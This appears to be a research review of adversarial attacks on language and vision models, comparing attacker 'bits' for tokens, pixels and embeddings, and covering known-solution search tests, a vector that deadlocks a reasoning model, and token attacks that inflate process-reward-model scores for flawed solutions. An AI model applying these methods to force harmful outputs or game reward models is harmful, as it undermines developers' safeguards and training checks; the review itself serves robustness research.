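The pixel attack did more damage, but it also had far more options. The number of options can be measured in bits, with each added bit doubling it. In an ordinary image file, a cap of 2/255 lets each value take any of five levels, which gives about 350,000 bits for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has about 28,000 versions that differ by one edit, or about 15 bits. When the attacker could change four characters, the smallest model's accuracy on news fell almost to zero. The photographs also had 1,000 possible labels and the articles only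 four, which makes a photograph easier to push into a wrong class.

Training on altered inputs protected the model only against attacks on the same type of input. With an image encoder trained on altered images, the smallest model classified 47.6% of attacked photographs correctly, but its accuracy on attacked news texts stayed at 44.5%. A text encoder trained on altered texts raised accuracy on attacked news to 60.1% but left accuracy on attacked photographs at zero. With both encoders, the model classified 46.0% of attacked photographs and 63.2% of attacked news texts correctly.

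Training the text encoder on random changes raised its accuracy on attacked news by 9.9 percentage points, about half the 18.7-point gain from training on changes selected to do damage. This was surprising because random noise had barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier. A random typo probably resembles a typo chosen by an attacker much more than random noise resembles a gradient attack.

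### A test with known solutions

When a search finds no adversarial text, the model may be robust or the search may be too weak. To distinguish the two, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested published searches on problems known to have solutions.

The researchers used GPT-2, a small language model that predicts the next token of a text. They took passages from Wikipedia, placed a million random token sequences in front of each, and recorded GPT-2's predictions. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", GPT-2 is likely to predict a closing bracket. They chose as targets rare predictions like this, which only about one in a million sequences produced. The search then had to find any sequence that produced the target.

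A one-in-a-million target can still have many solutions. GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens form about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and about 2,500 of these would produce such a target. Carlini and colleagues gave the attacker 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They ran ARCA, a search that generalises HotFlip, and GBDA, Guo and colleagues' method of optimising a table of probabilities. They also repeated the tests with more tokens than a solution required.

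| Tokens the search could use | Problems solved by ARCA | Problems solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Every problem had a solution, so each failure meant that the search had not found one. Both methods failed most of the time, even when given 100 tokens for a problem that ten could solve.

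The test was harder than the tasks these methods were designed for. When Guo and colleagues attacked BERT, they could change the whole text, and any wrong class counted as a success. In this test, the attacker had to produce one particular token out of about 50,000, and a fixed passage separated the attacker's tokens from the prediction. The low scores are therefore consistent with the earlier results on classifiers, and they show that a failed search is weak evidence of robustness.

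In the same study, pixel changes made every tested image-and-text model produce output that developers try to prevent. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better search methods could do the same with text alone. Within weeks, Andy Zou and colleagues published a stronger text search that succeeded.

Pixel attacks can also need better search methods when the goal is harder. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) reports that ordinary projected gradient descent failed to make LLaVA, one of the models in the 2023 study, produce an exact sequence of tokens. In the 2023 study, the goal was only to control how the output began.

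### Counting the attacker's bits

Weak searches may explain only part of the gap. Another part may come from how few options tokens offer. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) proposed that an attacker's power depends on how many bits the attacker controls compared with how many bits of output they want to determine.

Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so an attacker who chooses one token controls about 16 bits. The model converts each token into an embedding of 512 numbers, which are the activations passed to the rest of the network at that position. If each number has 16 bits of precision, an attacker who can set the embedding directly controls 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, more than 500 times as many.

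Fort gave the attacker the first few positions of a random text and measured how many random output tokens the attacker could dictate in half of all attempts. Dividing this number by the number of attacked positions gives the attack multiplier κ. The number of input bits per output bit is then

$$\chi_{\text{activations}}=\frac{d\,p}{\kappa\,\log_2 V},\qquad \chi_{\text{tokens}}=\frac{1}{\kappa_{\text{tokens}}}$$

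Here d is the number of activations per position, p is their precision in bits, and V is the vocabulary size. The second formula is simpler because an input token carries the same number of bits as an output token.

Fort attacked the activations by following the gradient for up to 300 steps, with no cap on the size of the changes. The attack on tokens tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the best one and moved on to the next position.

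| Pythia-70M | Attack on tokens | Attack on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per position | About 16 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens dictated per position | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Positions needed per output token | About 8 | About 1/24 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 8.3 | 21.7 |

Controlling a position's activations was about 200 times as powerful as controlling its token. Most of this difference disappears when measured per bit, which supports the idea that tokens protect a model largely by limiting the attacker's options. Fort describes tokenization as, in some sense, a very powerful defence.

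In the introduction, Fort says the two attacks are within a factor of two of each other per bit, but the detailed results give a factor of 2.6, with 21.7 input bits per output bit for the activation attack and 8.3 for the token attack. That calculation assumes that all 16 bits of every activation matter, and Fort thinks the model probably doesn't use them all. If only 12 bits mattered, the activation attack would need 16.3 input bits per output bit, just under twice as many as the token attack. With six bits, the two would be about equal. A factor of two is therefore plausible, but Fort did not measure how many bits matter.

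The figure for tokens is also uncertain. Dictating one output token took 11.7 input tokens, while dictating four took 33.4, or about eight each. The search was greedy and never returned to an earlier position, so a better search might need fewer tokens, which would widen the gap per bit. However, dictating arbitrary outputs requires at least as many input bits as output bits, because each input produces only one output.

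Fort suggests that tokens are more efficient per bit because the model was trained on tokens, not on arbitrary activations. Fort compared the two attacks only on the 70-million-parameter model but measured the activation attack on eight models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. The attack needed between 15 and 29 input bits per output bit on seven of them and 49 on Phi-1. On one of the larger models, limiting the attack to some of the activations at each position weakened it about as much as limiting it to fewer positions, as the theory predicts.

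### One vector for a whole text

Researchers working on text compression have tested something close to Fort's activation attack on larger models. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes how a single trained vector, placed at the start of the input, can make a model reproduce a long text. The target is real text instead of the random tokens used in Fort's attack.

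Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that a vector can appear to make a model reproduce a text when it doesn't. The usual test gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. A model that gets 99% of tokens right in this test may still fail to write the text by itself, because its mistakes are concentrated in the first two tokens and all later tokens depend on those. Tarasov and colleagues therefore extended the target one token at a time and continued only when the model reproduced the whole text so far. On average, one vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,438 tokens and Pythia-1.4B reproduce 430.

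Fort had dictated only about 128 tokens per position in Pythia-1.4B, but random tokens are harder to dictate than sentences from books, which the model can partly predict. The two results are much closer in bits, since Fort's 128 tokens carry about 2,000 bits and Tarasov and colleagues' vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by 1,639 bits. At 16-bit precision, their attack used about 20 input bits per output bit, compared with Fort's 16. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B is about 15, so Fort's estimate still holds for a model with eight billion parameters.

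These figures still depend on how well the search works. When Tarasov and colleagues made the search easier by restricting the vector to a smaller space, the information it supplied to SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 1,208 to 3,271 bits. The ratio fell from about 27 input bits per output bit to ten with the same model.

### From embeddings back to tokens

Some systems let outsiders influence activations directly. Fort's examples are models that convert images into activations and systems that insert retrieved documents as activations. But most users can submit only text, so an attack on embeddings helps them only if it still works after the embeddings are converted to real tokens.

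Small changes to embeddings often disappear in this conversion. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) measured changes to the embeddings of several tasks, then replaced each altered embedding with the nearest token and recovered the original text every time. The toy embedding of "good" also converted back to "good" when the attacker took a short step.

A larger change to an embedding may lead to a different token, but that token need not have the same effect. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vector that kept a model writing without reaching an answer. When they placed it before a maths problem, a Llama-based model reached the limit of 4,000 tokens on all 50 test problems, compared with 2% of them without the vector. The effect disappeared when they replaced the vector with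 the nearest token.

They tried several ways to make the attack survive:

- They added random noise to the vector during training, so that it would tolerate larger errors. It still worked with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of the model's own embedding values, but failed after conversion.
- They converted the vector to the nearest token every 300 steps and then continued training. The attack recovered after each conversion, but the next conversion disrupted it again.
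- They used other measures of distance, reduced the number of dimensions before conversion, and trained ten vectors instead of one. None of these changes solved the problem.

As with images, a model that tolerates random noise in an embedding vector may not tolerate a change in a particular direction, such as one that turns the vector into the embedding of a real token.

Another possible reason is that a token carries much less information than an embedding vector. A single token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 encodes about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536. Even the best token might not be able to reproduce the vector's effect. Zhang and colleagues converted vectors to nearby tokens and did not search the vocabulary for tokens that worked, so their result shows that this kind of conversion fails but does not rule out that some other text could have the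 same effect.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for real tokens to attack process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution and help train other models to reason. They started with flawed solutions to maths problems and added material that raised the scores. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single trained vector raised the scores substantially.

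To find real tokens, they optimised a table of probabilities, as GBDA does, and added a penalty on its entropy:

$$\Omega=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{v} p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v}$$

Here p is the probability of token v at position i. The sum is highest when all tokens are equally likely and zero when one token has all the probability at each position. The researchers increased the penalty during the search to gradually force the attack to choose real tokens, instead of rounding only at the end. The table shows the best average score on eight flawed solutions. Skywork and Qwen scores are defined differently, so they are not comparable.

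| Reward model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

On the small Skywork model, 100 tokens worked very well and also raised the average score on eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. One token had little effect. A hundred tokens contain roughly 1,700 bits, far fewer than the 16,000 or more in one vector of at least a thousand 16-bit numbers, so the need for many tokens is consistent with Fort's findings.

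The attack barely raised scores on the larger Skywork model and lowered them on Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to its scoring rule, which uses the lowest score of any step, so tokens that improve one step may still hurt the total by lowering another. They conclude that Qwen resists the attack, but the GPT-2 test is a reason for caution. Adding no tokens would have scored higher than adding the ones the search found, so the search may have failed to find good tokens.

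### Tokens computed from pixels

Tokens limit an attacker who has to choose them directly, but they offer much less protection when the model computes them from an image, because the attacker still controls the pixels. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) tested models that convert an image into a list of vectors, then replace each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook.

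For example, if two entries lie at 0 and 1, a vector at 0.48 becomes 0, but moving it to 0.52 makes it 1. A small change in the pixels can therefore cause a large change in the tokens. The attacker doesn't need to reach a particular token, as in the attacks on text embeddings, because many wrong tokens may be enough to spoil the classification.

Like a yes/no feature, the rounding step has no useful gradient, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the model passed the vectors on without rounding. Another attack doesn't use the labels and moves the vectors as far as possible from their original positions.

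Changes of at most 2/255 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the UniTok tokenizer from 99.2% to 0.0% on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The accuracy of a model built on another tokenizer fell from 93.6% to 2.6%. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained UniTok on altered images, the classifier correctly identified 92.1% of attacked Imagenette images, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered ones. On the full ImageNet, the same training raised accuracy under attack from zero to only 31.9%.

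### When success is hard to define

All these experiments had a measurable goal, such as a wrong label, a particular token or a higher score. In *Position*, first posted in February 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on large language models often lacks such a goal. They consider the robustness of these models harder to define, achieve and measure than that of image classifiers.

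An attack on an image classifier might count as successful if the classifier gives the wrong label and no pixel has changed by more than 8/255. Success is harder to define for a language model that writes freely, because there is no fixed list of wrong outputs and people may disagree about whether a particular answer is harmful. The right limit on the attacker is also unclear. The cap on pixel changes is meant to keep the image's correct label the same, but a developer who never wants a certain kind of output doesn't care how much the attacker changed the input.

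Automatic searches for attacks are also less reliable against language models than against image classifiers. On image classifiers they find worse failures than people do, but Rando and colleagues report that people still outperform them on language models. A defender therefore can't run a standard set of attacks and assume that a person would find nothing worse. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but that judge can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself. A defence that filters outputs with a similar model may also look better than it is, because it blocks the outputs that the judge would count as successful attacks. When companies update their models without notice, researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

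This argument applies less to spam or malware classifiers, which have a fixed set of answers. Researchers can tell whether a classifier labeled a malicious program "harmless" and test whether the program still works. But they still face the problem of limiting what the attacker can do.

Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that preventing a certain output in every context may be simpler than classifying every image correctly. They reply that the same information can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a request into harmless-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but see little progress against the strongest attacks.

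A third objection is that the field has moved from artificial problems to real security, so some loss of precision is worthwhile. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating real harm is valuable, but they recommend narrow, formally defined problems for research that aims to understand robustness. For example, attacks on text could be limited to adding a fixed number of tokens. The GPT-2 test already had such a limit, along with an exact target and a known solution.
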